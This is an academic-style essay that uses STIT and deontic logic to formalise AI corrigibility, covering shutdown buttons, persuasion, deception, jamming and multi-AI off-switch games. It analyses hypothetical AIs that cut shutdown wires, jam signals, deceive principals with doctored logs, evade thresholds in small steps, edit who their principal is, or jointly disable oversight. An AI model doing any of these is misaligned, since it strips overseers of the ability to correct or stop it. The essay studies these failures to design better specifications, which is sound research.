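In *Responsibility in (Non-)Probabilistic STIT*, Streit counts an agent as responsible for an outcome if it occurred and the agent had another action that would have made it less likely. Each world in the model has a weight, and an outcome's chance given A's choice is its share of the total weight in that choice. P's response can depend on what A does, so the model can represent the persuasion case without adjustment. In Report, P's pressing and waiting have equal weights, while in Persuade pressing has weight 1 and waiting has weight 99. If A persuades and P waits, A is responsible for P's waiting, because reporting would have cut its chance from 99% to 50%.

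Streit gives two versions of this definition, one that leaves the other agents' actions open and one that holds them fixed. The argument for holding them fixed comes from Sergot. Alice carries a vase outside, Bob does not, and rain ruins it. Alice could not have guaranteed the vase's safety, since Bob might have carried it outside, so she is not responsible under the ordinary counterfactual test. But given what Bob actually did, she could have kept it safe.

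This version gives the wrong answer for persuasion. If P's action is held fixed, the chance that P waits is 100% whatever A says, so A is responsible for nothing. Streit thinks the choice of version depends on what one is modelling, and that the fixed version suits agents who know what the others will do. By that rule, we would use the fixed version to judge an AI that could predict P perfectly, even though that version cannot detect persuasion.

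The open version holds A responsible too often. Suppose A could also beg P to press, which would raise the chance of a press to 99%. A is then responsible for P's waiting even after a plain report, because begging would have made waiting less likely. A ban on influence therefore has to compare A's choice with one designated alternative, rather than with everything else A could have done. Thornley's analysis suggests using as the baseline the probability g that P presses if A leaves the button alone. The ban would then exclude any choice that lowers the chance of a press below g. Because actions in plain stit logic have no names, designers would have to label the baseline choice or supply g as a number. They would also have to decide what counts as leaving the button alone for a system that talks to P all day.

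Streit's definition should also drop the condition that the outcome occurred, so that a specification judges the agent's choice regardless of luck. With that condition, A is not responsible for P's waiting on the one occasion in a hundred when P presses despite A's speech, because P did not wait. Broersen has studied such cases as moral luck, where an agent escapes blame because a likely bad result happens not to occur.

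Every version needs a probability model of the principal, and the source of the probabilities affects the verdict. In Broersen's logic, the probabilities are A's own beliefs, so an AI that underestimates its persuasiveness can pass the test. Streit treats them as objective chances, which someone would have to estimate. Expected Act Utilitarian logic, a deontic stit logic for learning agents, takes them from the agent's decision model. To apply the ban itself, A needs the same thing a manipulator needs, a good model of how its messages affect P.

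A can also get around a threshold in small steps. If the ban allows any choice that lowers the chance of a press by less than five percentage points, ten messages that each lower it by 4.9 points will take it from 50% to 1%. To catch this, the test has to apply to A's whole policy, and the baseline has to stay fixed at the chance of a press before the first message.

### Deception and acting knowingly

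Suppose A truthfully tells P that it has repaired the fault that worried P, and the chance of a press falls from 50% to 1%. The numbers are the same as in the persuasion case, but nobody would want to forbid the report. The logic needs operators for knowledge and belief to distinguish an honest report from a lie.

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2021), in *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*, provide both. K_A φ is true if φ holds in every situation that A cannot tell apart from the actual one. B_P φ is true if P, given what P knows, assigns φ probability 1. Let ψ be a false statement about the past, such as "A made no copy of itself on Monday". Combining these operators with dstit gives a new formula for deception:

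K_A ¬ψ ∧ [A dstit: X B_P ψ]

A knows that ψ is false and sees to it that P believes ψ at the next moment. The formula concerns P's belief rather than A's words, so a doctored log or a true but misleading statement counts as much as a lie. The honest repair report does not count, because P's resulting belief is true.

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen give an example in which a hospital chart wrongly implies that a patient has an empty stomach, so the anaesthetist gives an anaesthetic and the patient dies. She caused the death, but she is not culpable because she acted on a justified false belief. A principal who is deceived by a doctored log into leaving a dangerous system running is in the same position.

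The formula is too strict in two ways. First, if P might doubt the log, A has not guaranteed the belief and so does not count as deceiving P under the formula. Replacing dstit with Broersen's probabilistic operator helps, and works better here than it did for pressing, because P's belief can be settled at the next moment even if P's decision is not. Second, belief here means complete certainty, so a lie that raises P's confidence from 10% to 95% creates no belief. A usable definition would have to compare degrees of confidence.

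Knowledge operators can also express that A disables the button knowingly, as K_A [A dstit: D]. Horty and Pacuit use a single operator for this, which *Neighbourhood semantics and axioms for strategic fragment of classical stit logic* (2022) explains as performing a type of action that one knows to guarantee the result. If A tidies a server room and unplugs a cable without knowing that it carries the shutdown signal, A disables the button, but not knowingly. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts (full paper with proofs)* (2019) would excuse such agents, as it would doctors who fail to stop a patient's bleeding because they do not know how. That is reasonable when assigning blame, but a design requirement that banned only knowing interference would leave P with a disabled button and favour systems that avoid finding out what their actions do. The prohibition should cover unknowing interference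 too, and knowledge should affect only how serious a violation is.

Adding knowledge to the logic does not help it describe persuasion. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen assume that agents know nothing about the outcome beyond what their own choice settles. So while P is still free to press, A cannot know that P will wait, and "A knowingly makes P wait" is false however effective A's speech is.

*From BDI and stit to bdi-stit logic* (2008) adds operators for desire and intention as well as belief. A specification could use them to distinguish a log entry that misleads by accident from one that A wrote to mislead. Designers would still need a criterion for when a program intends something.

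Some manipulation involves no false belief. A can flatter P, wear P down with forty requests for confirmation, or make a threat that it would carry out. The deception formula misses all three, while the probability test catches them but also catches the honest repair report. Allowing A to lower the chance of a press only by giving P true beliefs would still permit the sincere threat. A better baseline might be how likely P would be to press if P were well informed and under no pressure. A stit model can include this probability, but the logic cannot determine what it should be.

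## Allowing the principal to act: ability and control

Even a well-informed principal under no pressure needs some way to act. People often say that a corrigible AI must "allow" its principal to shut it down. This can mean that P has permission to press the button (a norm), that A does not stop P (a fact about A's conduct), or that P is able to shut A down (a fact about P's choices).

Having permission to shut A down, being able to do it, and not being hindered by A are three different conditions. After A cuts the wire, P still has permission to shut A down but can't. If lightning destroys the wire, P can't shut A down even though A has done nothing to stop P. A burglar who reaches a working button can shut A down, and A might not get in his way, but he has no permission.

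### Ability

In stit logic, P is able to bring about φ if ◇[P cstit: φ] is true, which means that P has a choice that guarantees φ. P need not make that choice. At m1, P is able to shut A down on h2 as well as h1, although on h2 P waits. The requirement that A never take this ability away is the ban from the previous section, applied at every moment:

G ¬[A dstit: X ¬◇[P cstit: F *off*]]

A simpler requirement, that P always be able to shut A down, would be violated even if lightning took that ability away. The ban avoids this, but it allows A to do its most dangerous work while P is asleep. P has only one choice then, so P can't stop A, and A has not brought this about.

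Engineers also care about what A is unable to do. In *A Logic of Inability*, Wang (2026) gives inability its own operator, partly because people can trust a containment mechanism only if the contained system is unable to bypass it. Wang distinguishes inability from failure. P may be able to stop A but not do so, and A may shut down by luck even though nobody was able to guarantee it.

### Liberty, claim, power and immunity

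The theory of normative positions, which Stig Kanger began and Lars Lindahl and Marek Sergot developed, covers permission. The theory combines an operator for obligation or permission with one for action, then works out which combinations are consistent. Lindahl's simplest case has one agent and one state of affairs. Let D again be P's loss of the power to stop A. A can see to D, see to ¬D, or do neither. A consistent set of norms permits at least one of these, which gives 2³ − 1 = 7 positions.

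Banning interference rules out the four positions that permit A to see to D. Of the remaining three, one obliges A to see to ¬D, which a system with no access to the wire cannot do. Another obliges A to see to neither D nor ¬D, which is impossible in the button case, because leaving intact a wire that A could have cut counts as seeing to it that P keeps the power. The only position left permits A either to protect P's power or to do nothing about it.

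Lindahl's seven positions concern only A. The legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld classified relations between two parties, and Rong and Ding express several of them in deontic stit logic. They write O_A φ for "A ought to see to φ", which is true if φ holds on every history in A's allowed choices. Adapted to shutdown, with the last formula obtained by negating a power, four of Hohfeld's notions come out as follows:

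| Notion | In the shutdown case | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Liberty (Hohfeld's "privilege") | P has no duty to refrain from shutting A down | ¬O_P ¬[P cstit: F *off*] |
| Claim | A owes it to P not to disable the button | O_A ¬[A dstit: D] |
| Power | P can put A under a duty to shut down | ◇[P cstit: X O_A [A cstit: F *off*]] |
| Immunity | A cannot release itself from its duty not to interfere | ¬◇[A cstit: X ¬O_A ¬[A dstit: D]] |

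"The principal may shut it down, and the AI may not prevent it" therefore combines a liberty with a claim. The liberty alone would give P little protection. Two shoppers are both at liberty to buy the last loaf, and neither wrongs the other by getting there first. If P had only a liberty, A could likewise get to the button first and prevent the shutdown without wronging P.

Power in Hohfeld's sense is the ability to change what someone ought to do, which differs from the physical ability to stop a machine. P needs this power when shutdown depends on A's compliance, but not in the button case, where the wire stops A whatever A's duties are. Immunity protects P against an AI that leaves the wire alone and instead edits the record of who its principal is. If A could appoint a new principal who then waived the duty not to interfere, A could cut the wire without breaking any rule.

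The liberty formula is stronger than everyday permission. Once the wire is cut, the formula is false, because none of P's choices, allowed or not, would shut A down. The other three formulas can still be true, so a specification built from them alone could leave P with a claim, a power and an immunity but unable to guarantee that A stops.

### When A could jam the signal

The definition of ability has a problem when A and P act at the same time. Suppose the button works by radio. At a moment m, A chooses Jam or Leave while P chooses Press or Wait, and A switches off only if it leaves the signal alone and P presses the button.

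| | P presses | P waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A leaves the signal alone** | j1: A goes off | j2: A stays on |
| **A jams the signal** | j3: A stays on | j4: A stays on |

P alone cannot guarantee shutdown here, just as P could not when A was able to cut the wire as P pressed. Pressing is the choice {j1, j3}, and A stays on in j3. The formula ◇[P cstit: F *off*] is therefore false at m on all four histories, including j1, where P presses and A goes off as it should. P counts as unable to stop A merely because A could have jammed the signal.

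Fixing the order of moves solves this problem for the wire, but not for a jammer that A can switch on at any time. The ban on removing P's ability also fails if the jammer is a permanent part of A, because P's inability is then settled in advance and A never *sees to* it. A can therefore jam every signal P sends without violating the ban.

A better test would look at what A actually chooses. Let ⟨A cstit⟩φ abbreviate ¬[A cstit: ¬φ], which is true if A's choice leaves φ open. Schwarzentruber and Semmling, in *STIT is dangerously undecidable*, read this operator as "does not prevent". Combining it with group choice gives a new formula for shutdown:

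⟨A cstit⟩[{A, P} cstit: F *off*]

In words, given A's actual choice, P has a choice that completes shutdown. It can be checked at m in three steps.

1. On j1, the joint choice of A and P is {j1}, and A goes off. So [{A, P} cstit: F *off*] is true on j1.
2. A's choice to leave the signal alone is {j1, j2}, which contains j1. The whole formula is therefore true on both j1 and j2.
3. A's choice to jam is {j3, j4}. The joint choices there are {j3} and {j4}, and A stays on in both, so the formula is false on both.

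The formula thus separates leaving from jamming whether or not P presses, but it works only at moments when P can act. At m0 in the original button case, P has nothing to press yet, so the formula is false even if A keeps the wire. With X in front, the formula is correctly true for Keep and false for Cut at m0.

Grossi, Lorini and Schwarzentruber (2015), in *The Ceteris Paribus Structure of Logics of Game Forms*, discuss a related notion, contingent ability, which is what an agent can achieve if everyone else sticks to their current choices. By contrast, ◇[P cstit: φ] requires that P can ensure φ whatever the others do. They translate contingent ability into stit as "everyone else does not prevent φ". With only two agents, P's contingent ability to achieve F *off* is expressed by ⟨A cstit⟩F *off*, which needs no group operator.

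The shorter and longer formulas have the same truth values in the jamming table, because there A's and P's choices together always fix the outcome. But suppose the jammer lets half of all signals through. When A jams, shutdown is still possible, so the shorter formula is true and A passes. The longer formula is false, because no choice by P guarantees shutdown. The longer formula is so strict that a button which fails once in a million presses makes it false even when A leaves the button alone.

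The original definition of ability is still useful. A principal who can stop A only as long as A chooses not to jam is relying on A's good behaviour, and Wang's point about containment suggests that engineers should not rely on that. Engineers decide whether A has a jammer, so they can reasonably be held to ◇[P cstit: F *off*]. If A builds a jammer itself, it violates the original ban. The group formula is for judging an AI that already has a jammer.

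Showing that A cannot guarantee its own survival isn't enough either. As Wang stresses, one side's inability to ensure an outcome doesn't mean that the other side can ensure the opposite. Suppose the button can transmit on either of two channels, P picks one, and A can jam only one at a time. A cannot guarantee that it stays on, because P might use the open channel, but P cannot guarantee shutdown, because A might jam the channel P uses.

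The group formula does badly in this case because A passes the test even while jamming a channel, since P could complete the shutdown by using the other one. If there were a hundred channels and A jammed ninety-nine, A would still pass, though a principal choosing at random would have only a one in a hundred chance of success. The formula lets P's choice depend on A's, but P may not know what A is doing. As with the red and green buttons, a usable requirement has to cover what P knows how to do.

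### The price of group operators

Designers need to know whether their requirements are consistent and whether one follows from another. Both questions reduce to satisfiability, which is whether any model makes a given formula true. For stit logic with individual agents and no temporal operators, an algorithm can always decide satisfiability, though it may take exponential time. Herzig and Schwarzentruber (2008), in *Properties of logics of individual and group agency*, proved that no algorithm can do so for the full language of group stit with three or more agents. No finite set of axioms captures that logic either, at least with the standard rules of inference.

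The proof arranges the combinations of three agents' choices in a three-dimensional grid. "Everyone except A sees to φ" is true at a point if φ holds all along the line through that point on which only A's choice varies. Similar operators for the other two agents run along the other two directions, and logicians already knew that a logic with operators in three such directions is undecidable. Contingent ability uses these same operators, so describing what two AIs and a principal could each do, given the choices of the other two, already requires the operators that make group stit undecidable.

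The threshold is three agents, although two papers, one by Schwarzentruber and Semmling and the other by Grossi and colleagues, give it as more than three. A and P are only two agents, but adding a second AI or treating nature as an agent brings the total to three.

One way round the result is to use only nested groups, where for any two groups, one contains the other. Herzig and Schwarzentruber report that satisfiability is then NP-complete, as it is for ordinary propositional logic. This covers the group formula if *F off* is treated as a basic statement, because the formula mentions only {A} and {A, P}. A specification that also describes what P can do alone adds {P}, which breaks the nesting because neither {A} nor {P} contains the other.

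Grossi and colleagues show that group stit without time becomes decidable if the number of actions each agent has is limited. A controller with a dozen commands meets this condition. An AI that writes text of limited length also has finitely many actions, but probably far too many for the method to be practical.

Schwarzentruber and Semmling restrict the grammar instead. One of their fragments can express "P can guarantee shutdown", and its satisfiability problem is NP-complete for any fixed number of agents. But none of the fragments allows one stit operator inside another, which the group formula needs. Even without such nesting, allowing negation everywhere in their grammar makes satisfiability undecidable again.

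Adding time makes reasoning in the logic harder. *Concurrent Game Structures for Temporal STIT Logic* (Boudou and Lorini, 2018) studies a language with operators for "next" and "until". With more than two agents, the logic is undecidable, even if no group has more than two members. With individual agents only, it is decidable, but the time needed can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. Alternating-time temporal logic takes less computation because it combines possibility and group action into one operator, so it can describe what A can do but not what A is doing.

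These results concern reasoning about all possible models. A designer can still evaluate a group formula in one finite model, as in the jamming table, however many agents there are.

### Several AIs

Group operators are hard to avoid when P has several AIs to control. Suppose again that the shutdown signal has two parallel routes, and that each is a wire, one looked after by A1 and the other by A2. If both AIs cut their wires simultaneously, neither has individually seen to the failure, so each obeys the ban on disabling the button. But [{A1, A2} dstit: D] is true, so together they have disabled it.

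The obvious remedy is to apply the ban to groups. With *n* AIs there are 2ⁿ − 1 groups, but one formula covers them all. If a group's choice guarantees an outcome, so does the choice of any larger group containing it, so a ban on all the AIs jointly seeing to D also bans every smaller group from doing so. The group must exclude P, because otherwise P's choosing to dismantle the button would violate the ban. In stit logic, any set of agents is a group, whether or not they have communicated, so showing a violation doesn't require proof that the AIs conspired.

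It is less clear what each agent must do to comply. A1 can safely cut its wire for maintenance only if A2 keeps its own, and vice versa. Rong and Ding give each agent its own ought operator because legal duties fall on individual agents, often regardless of what others do at the same time. They note that an ought belonging to no particular agent could prescribe coordinated behaviour, but think the law should not use one. A designer who agrees would have to give each AI a stricter duty than the group ban implies, such as not cutting its wire unless the other AI has already confirmed that it will keep its own.

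AIs can also give one another reasons to stop deferring to humans. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) extends a game that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017. In the original game, an AI can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for a human to approve the action or switch the AI off. The AI is unsure how much the human would value the action. It counts as corrigible if it expects waiting to be at least as good as either alternative.

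Waiting for the human can lead to a worse outcome if the human sometimes makes the wrong decision. Suppose the AI's beliefs about the value of the action follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and let β measure how erratic the human is. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the AI is corrigible exactly when |μ| ≤ σ²/2β. The AI therefore doesn't wait if it is confident enough in its own judgement or considers the human's judgement unreliable enough.

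With several AIs, the paper calls the group corrigible if two conditions hold. Everyone waiting must be a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent would gain by changing its choice alone. And there must be no equilibrium in which some agent strictly prefers acting or switching off to waiting. The main illustration is a cyber crisis in which two nations' AIs both detect a threat. The game is symmetric, and A1's payoffs are:

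| A1's choice | A2 acts | A2 waits | A2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Wait | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If A2 is off, A1 does best by waiting, so each AI is corrigible on its own. When both are on, there is an equilibrium in which both wait and each gets 6. But if A1 expects A2 to act, it gets 3 by acting and 2 by waiting. There is therefore a second equilibrium in which both act and each gets 3, so the pair is not corrigible.

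The numbers in this example were chosen to make the point, so it shows only that such a failure can happen. The paper's theorems give a better idea of when it happens. If the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values, individually corrigible agents are always corrigible as a group. This result can fail if the combined value differs even slightly from the sum. With σ = β = 1, an AI on its own waits when μ is between −0.5 and 0.5, so it waits at μ = 0.4. If the two actions together are worth 0.15 more than the sum of their separate values and the AI expects the other agent to act, its own action adds 0.55 on average, and it acts without asking.

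Agrawal and colleagues leave open whether the problem gets worse with more than two agents, and their model has no communication or sequential moves. Their definition of incorrigibility is also broad enough to include an AI that switches itself off without waiting, which is a much smaller worry than one that refuses to stop.

A stit rule that bans each AI from taking away its principal's chance to stop its actions would forbid what happens in the cyber crisis. An AI that acts without waiting takes away that chance by its own choice, whatever the other AI does. The other AI's presence only gives it a reason to break the rule. In the case of the two wires, both AIs follow the individual rule and P still loses control of them.

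## What the AI ought to do: duties derived from values and duties laid down directly

To turn the bans on interference into duties, a logic has to separate the choices A may make from those it may not. Rong and Ding's operator O_A takes A's allowed choices as given, while other deontic stit logics calculate them from values attached to histories.

### What ought to be and what someone ought to do

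*Session 10*, a later set of notes from the Bochum logic course, separates what ought to be the case from what someone ought to do. Its example is "Albert ought to win the medal", which can mean that he deserves it or that he had better train hard. "P ought to be able to stop A" has the same ambiguity, because it may mean only that this ought to be the case, without giving anyone a duty.

Many philosophers have tried to reduce duties to statements about what ought to be. According to the Meinong-Chisholm thesis, an agent ought to do something if and only if it ought to be that the agent does it. In a stit model, "it ought to be that φ" is true at a moment if φ is true on all the best histories through that moment.

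John Horty's book *Agency and Deontic Logic* (2001) rejects the thesis that you ought to do whatever it ought to be that you do. His counterexample is a bet in which you can keep $5 or gamble it, ending up with $10 if you win and nothing if you lose. On the best history you gamble and win, so it ought to be that you gamble. But it doesn't follow that you ought to gamble, because you can't choose to win. Bartha's (2002) review of the book finds it doubly strange that the thesis implies you ought to gamble whatever the odds. *Personal and impersonal obligation* also argues that the thesis is false, and that any similar reduction faces a general problem.

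A version of the bet arises with shutdown. Suppose maintaining a working button slightly lowers the value of a history. The best history is then one where A cuts the wire and P never needs the button. According to the thesis, A ought to cut the wire, which amounts to betting that P will never need the button.

### The dominance ought

Horty's alternative compares choices. Its definition has six steps:

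1. Each history h has a number, Value(h), which stays the same from moment to moment.
2. A set of histories Y is at least as good as a set X if every history in Y has at least as high a value as every history in X.
3. A *state* is one combination of simultaneous choices by all the agents other than A.
4. A's choice K′ weakly dominates K if, in every state S, the histories in both K′ and S are at least as good as the histories in both K and S. K′ dominates K if it weakly dominates K and K does not weakly dominate K′.
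5. A choice is optimal if no other choice of A's dominates it.
6. A ought to see to it that φ, written ⊙[A cstit: φ], if φ is true on every history in every optimal choice.

In the gambling case, keeping the money yields 5, and gambling yields 10 or 0. Neither choice dominates the other, so under this definition you have no duty either to gamble or to keep the money. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2020) uses the same definition to analyse safety rules that Intel proposed for self-driving cars.

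The states matter when someone else's choice affects the result. *Session 10* describes a student whose examiner may be strict or lenient. Slacking with the lenient examiner may be better than studying with the strict one, so studying is not better on every history. But studying is better than slacking with each examiner, so the student ought to study.

Because the operator uses cstit, anything already settled counts as a duty. At m1′, after A has cut the wire, P's inability to stop A is settled, so A "ought" to see to it that P can't stop A. McNamara, in another review of *Agency and Deontic Logic*, objects to the same feature in Horty's account of what ought to be, because it is now settled that some children will die of starvation, but that ought not to be the case. For duties, a modeller can avoid the problem by writing ⊙[A cstit: [A dstit: φ]], which is false whenever φ is settled. Shea-Blymyer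 and Abbas keep cstit as the outer operator because it gives a simpler logic.

### The button case with numbers

Suppose that in the original button case A values only staying on, and that P loses some work if A shuts down but much more if A keeps running after P has tried to stop it.

| History | What happens | A's values | P's values |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | A keeps the wire, P presses, A goes off | 0 | 5 |
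| h2 | A keeps the wire, P waits, A stays on | 10 | 10 |
| h3 | A cuts the wire, P presses, A stays on | 10 | −10 |
| h4 | A cuts the wire, P waits, A stays on | 10 | 10 |

P decides nothing at m0, so there is only one state to consider. With A's values, Keep yields 0 or 10 and Cut always yields 10, so Cut dominates Keep and is the only optimal choice. Therefore ⊙[A cstit: D] is true, which means that A ought to make itself impossible to stop, even though Soares and colleagues wanted to remove the incentive to do so.

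With P's values, Keep yields 5 or 10 and Cut yields −10 or 10. Neither choice is at least as good as the other, because Cut's −10 is less than Keep's 5, and Keep's 5 (in h1) is less than Cut's 10 (in h4). Both choices are therefore optimal, and A has no duty to keep the button working, even though P stands to lose a great deal and gain nothing if A cuts the wire.

Now suppose that P chooses at the same moment as A, which gives two states. If P presses, Keep yields 5 and Cut yields −10. If P waits, both yield 10. Keep dominates Cut, so A ought to keep the wire intact. Only the timing of P's choice has changed from the previous case. Horty acknowledged that his states leave out nature and other agents' later choices. The omission matters here because P will usually decide whether to press after seeing what A has done.

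Counting P's later choice as a state would be risky. *Session 10* takes another example from Horty, in which a student deciding whether to study considers passing and failing separately. Passing is worth 4 if she studies and 6 if she slacks, while failing is worth 0 if she studies and 2 if she slacks. Slacking is better by 2 in either case, but studying makes her more likely to pass. If studying raises her chance of passing from 10% to 80%, it has an expected value of 3.2, while slacking has only 2.4. Reasoning case by case is unreliable when the agent's own choice affects which case occurs, and what A does to the wire may well affect whether P presses.

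Another approach is to give P's choice a probability and compare expected values. With P's values and a probability p that P presses:

- Keep is worth 5p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 5p.
- Cut is worth −10p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 20p.

Keep is better by 15p, so A ought to keep the wire whenever p is above 0. With A's own values, Keep is worth 10 − 10p and Cut is worth 10, so A still ought to cut.

The duty derived from P's values is fragile, though. If keeping the button working lowers the value of Keep by 0.15, Keep is better only if the chance of a press is above 1%. An AI confident that P will never want to stop it would then conclude that it ought to cut the wire.

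The calculation also assumes that P is equally likely to press whatever A does. Suppose instead that P has a 20% chance of pressing if the wire is intact, but only a 1% chance if A has cut it, because P knows that pressing would be pointless. Keep is then worth 9 and Cut 9.8, so A ought to cut the wire even by P's values. The mistake is in the value of h4, which is 10 whether P waits because all is well or because P has given up. A modeller would have to split h4 according to whether P wanted A to stop.

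### Whose values, and how many duties

These results depend heavily on the values. Horty gives each history a single value for everyone, and Bartha objects that only a utilitarian can justify this. The gambling problem takes the gambler's point of view. If the bookmaker's winnings count equally, all the outcomes are equally good. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas assume that all agents share a goal. That is reasonable for cars trying to avoid collisions, but corrigibility matters most when A's goals may differ from P's.

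Bartha suggests letting values vary between agents. A specification could then derive A's duties from P's values, but someone would first have to work out what those values are, and corrigibility was supposed to make that unnecessary.

The dependence on values is especially clear in learning agents. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Makarova and Abbas, uses a logic in which an action is optimal if no other action has a higher expected value. An agent is obliged to bring about whatever its optimal strategy brings about, so it meets its obligations by acting optimally. If the only reward favoured staying on, an agent that cut the wire to collect it would have done its duty. Makarova and Abbas therefore separate the reward for the agent's task from the values that determine its obligations.

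Another problem is that dominance yields very few duties. McNamara gives the example of someone who must drive to an appointment. At any junction another driver might run a red light and kill him, so driving does not dominate staying at home, and he has no duty to keep the appointment. The duty to keep the wire can disappear just as easily. We can add a burglar, who might press the button at a dangerous moment, to the version where P and A choose simultaneously. If the burglar's press is worth −20 with the wire intact and 10 with it cut, Keep no longer dominates Cut, however unlikely the burglar is.

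Horty avoids expected values because he thinks probabilities, especially of agents' choices, are often unavailable or meaningless. McNamara replies that people facing ordinary uncertainty rely on something more than dominance, or something different from it, without using expected values. He does not claim to know what it is.

Dominance can also give a group a duty that none of its members has. Take the two AIs that look after parallel shutdown wires, and suppose that cutting one wire for maintenance is useful as long as the other survives:

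| | A2 keeps its wire | A2 cuts its wire |
|---|---|---|
| **A1 keeps its wire** | 10 | 11 |
| **A1 cuts its wire** | 11 | −10 |

A1 does better by cutting its wire if A2 keeps its own, and by keeping its wire if A2 cuts. The same is true of A2, so neither has a duty to keep its wire. The pair's two optimal joint choices each leave exactly one wire intact, so together they ought to leave P a working wire. But if both cut, neither violates a duty of its own. In a similar case in *Session 10*, two friends together ought to invite two guests, but neither has a duty to invite either guest in particular.

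### Declaring the duty directly

Van Berkel and Lyon define duties without using values in *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic*. The modeller declares which histories are ideal for each agent at each moment, and an agent ought to see to whatever is true on all of its ideal histories. Lyon and van Berkel write this as ⊗_A φ. Every agent must have at least one ideal history among those still open. If one history in a choice is ideal, so are all the others in that choice, because an agent can't select among them.

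In the button case, the modeller can declare Keep to be ideal at m0. Then ⊗_A ¬D is true, and so is ⊗_A ¬[A dstit: D]. Nobody has to estimate how likely P is to press or judge whether pressing would be wise.

A modeller can also settle matters of convention by declaring duties directly. Lyon and van Berkel describe two cyclists, Jade and Kai, riding towards each other. They avoid a collision if both keep left or both keep right. If avoiding a collision is all that matters, neither option dominates the other for Jade, because her best choice depends on Kai's. British traffic law nevertheless obliges both to keep left, and the modeller can declare that choice ideal. Who counts as A's principal may also be partly a matter of convention, which a table of outcomes probably could not determine.

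In this logic, as in Horty's, an agent can do whatever it ought to do, so A cannot have a duty to see to ¬D if lightning might destroy the wire. But A always has a choice that complies with the prohibition on seeing to D, because if all of A's choices guaranteed D, then D would be settled and A would not deliberatively see to it.

Two rules can still conflict. If one requires A to stop at once and another forbids it to drop a girder, A may have no choice that satisfies both. Since every agent must have an ideal choice, the modeller has to decide which rule takes priority before building the model.

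Lyon and van Berkel report that one can transform Horty's models, which derive duties from utilities, into equivalent models without utilities. The reverse is also easy at a single moment. We can give a history the value 1 if every agent makes an ideal choice on it, and 0 otherwise. When all the other agents make ideal choices, an agent A's ideal choices yield 1 and its other choices yield 0. If any other agent makes a non-ideal choice, all of A's choices yield 0. So A's optimal choices are exactly its ideal ones.

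Once A has broken the rule and the wire has gone, these two-valued utilities give no guidance about what to do next, because both histories through m1′ have the value 0. To represent contrary-to-duty obligations, which come into force when an agent has violated another obligation, a modeller must either declare new ideal histories at m1′ or use values that rank some violations above others.

### When the values come from the norm

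Makarova and Abbas raise a deeper objection to deriving duties from values. They imagine a home-care robot that reminds someone to take medication, helps with showering and makes breakfast. On most days breakfast should follow the shower, medication should follow breakfast except on fasting days, and the person may linger over coffee. Writing a reward that produces these duties and permissions is much harder than rewarding the robot for speed.

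Other researchers have proved that, for some requirements about behaviour over time, no step-by-step reward ensures that the best-rewarded behaviour satisfies the requirement. For a norm of this kind, values have to be assigned to whole histories. The obvious criterion for giving a history a high value is whether it complies with the norm, but then the derivation is circular, because the values that should explain the duty come from the duty. Makarova and Abbas think this seems to make the values unnecessary, contrary to the basic premise of oughts in stit logic. Their argument depends on the impossibility results extending to the probabilistic temporal logic they use, which they suspect but have not shown.

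The button case has a simple version of the same circularity. With P's values, dominance gave A no duty at m0 to keep the wire, because h4 was worth more than h1. Lowering h4 from 10 to 5 produces the duty. But on both h2 and h4, P waits and A stays on, and the histories differ only in whether A cuts the wire. The lower value is therefore a penalty for cutting the wire, and the modeller derives the ban from a value that already encodes it.

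The duty can sometimes be derived from values without circularity. When P chose at the same moment as A, or pressed with a known probability, the duty followed from what P wanted to happen, without penalising cutting in itself. Such values explain why the duty exists and how much it matters relative to other things. But the duty holds only while the probabilities and values favour keeping the button working. Designers who want A to keep it working even when A is sure that P won't need it must lay the duty down directly or build it into the values.

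### What the agent knows and believes

The dominance ought does not depend on what A knows. Suppose A has to replace an idle cable but doesn't know whether it is the red one or the green one. The other cable carries the shutdown signal. Unplugging the idle cable is worth 10, unplugging the signal cable is worth −10, and leaving both alone is worth 5.

If the red cable is idle, A ought to unplug it, and if the green cable is idle, A ought to unplug that one. Either way, A ought to unplug a cable, and A knows this. Horty noticed the problem in a puzzle about a hidden coin, in which an agent gets €10 for betting correctly, nothing for betting wrongly and €5 for not betting. Under the dominance ought, the agent knows that it ought to bet.

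*A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2019) responds by distinguishing two kinds of duty. The objective ought is Horty's. The subjective ought compares actions across all the situations the agent cannot tell apart, and one action weakly dominates another only if it is at least as good in each of them. Unplugging the red cable is worth 10 in one situation and −10 in the other, while leaving both cables alone is worth 5 in each. Neither action dominates the other, so A has no subjective duty to unplug a cable but, unfortunately, none to leave them alone either. It would have a duty to leave them alone if doing so were also worth 10, since unplugging a cable could then do no better and might do worse.

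Agents in this logic always know their subjective duties and can knowingly fulfil them. Neither is guaranteed for objective duties. In another of Horty's coin puzzles, where not betting wins nothing, the agent knows that it ought to win but does not know how.

Two years later, Ramírez Abarca and Broersen added a third ought, based on the agent's beliefs. It requires whatever results from every action that maximises expected utility under the agent's own probabilities. If A thinks that each cable is equally likely to be idle, unplugging one has an expected value of 0, so A ought to leave both alone. If A thinks the red cable is idle with probability q, unplugging it has an expected value of 20q − 10, which exceeds the 5 from leaving both alone once q is above 75%. An AI that is 80% sure is in a similar position to the anaesthetist with the wrong chart. It ought to pull the red cable, despite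 a one in five chance of disconnecting the shutdown signal.

An auditor who knows which cable is which can use the objective ought, but A cannot follow it without the same information. The belief-based ought does guide A, but it requires less caution as A becomes more confident, and overconfidence is one of the faults that P might need to correct. A direct rule could make it ideal to leave both cables alone unless A *knows* which one is idle. If A has any doubt, it doesn't know this, and the rule would forbid the repair. Such a strict rule seems acceptable for a shutdown cable, but not for every cable.

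### A duty to stop, or to do something worse

If A ought to stop, then A stops on every history in every optimal choice. On each of those histories it is also true that A either stops or copies itself to another server, so A ought to stop or copy itself. Alf Ross raised this problem in 1941 with the example of a duty to post a letter, which seems to entail a duty to post it or burn it. Duties declared directly have the same problem, because they too consist of whatever is true on all the ideal histories.

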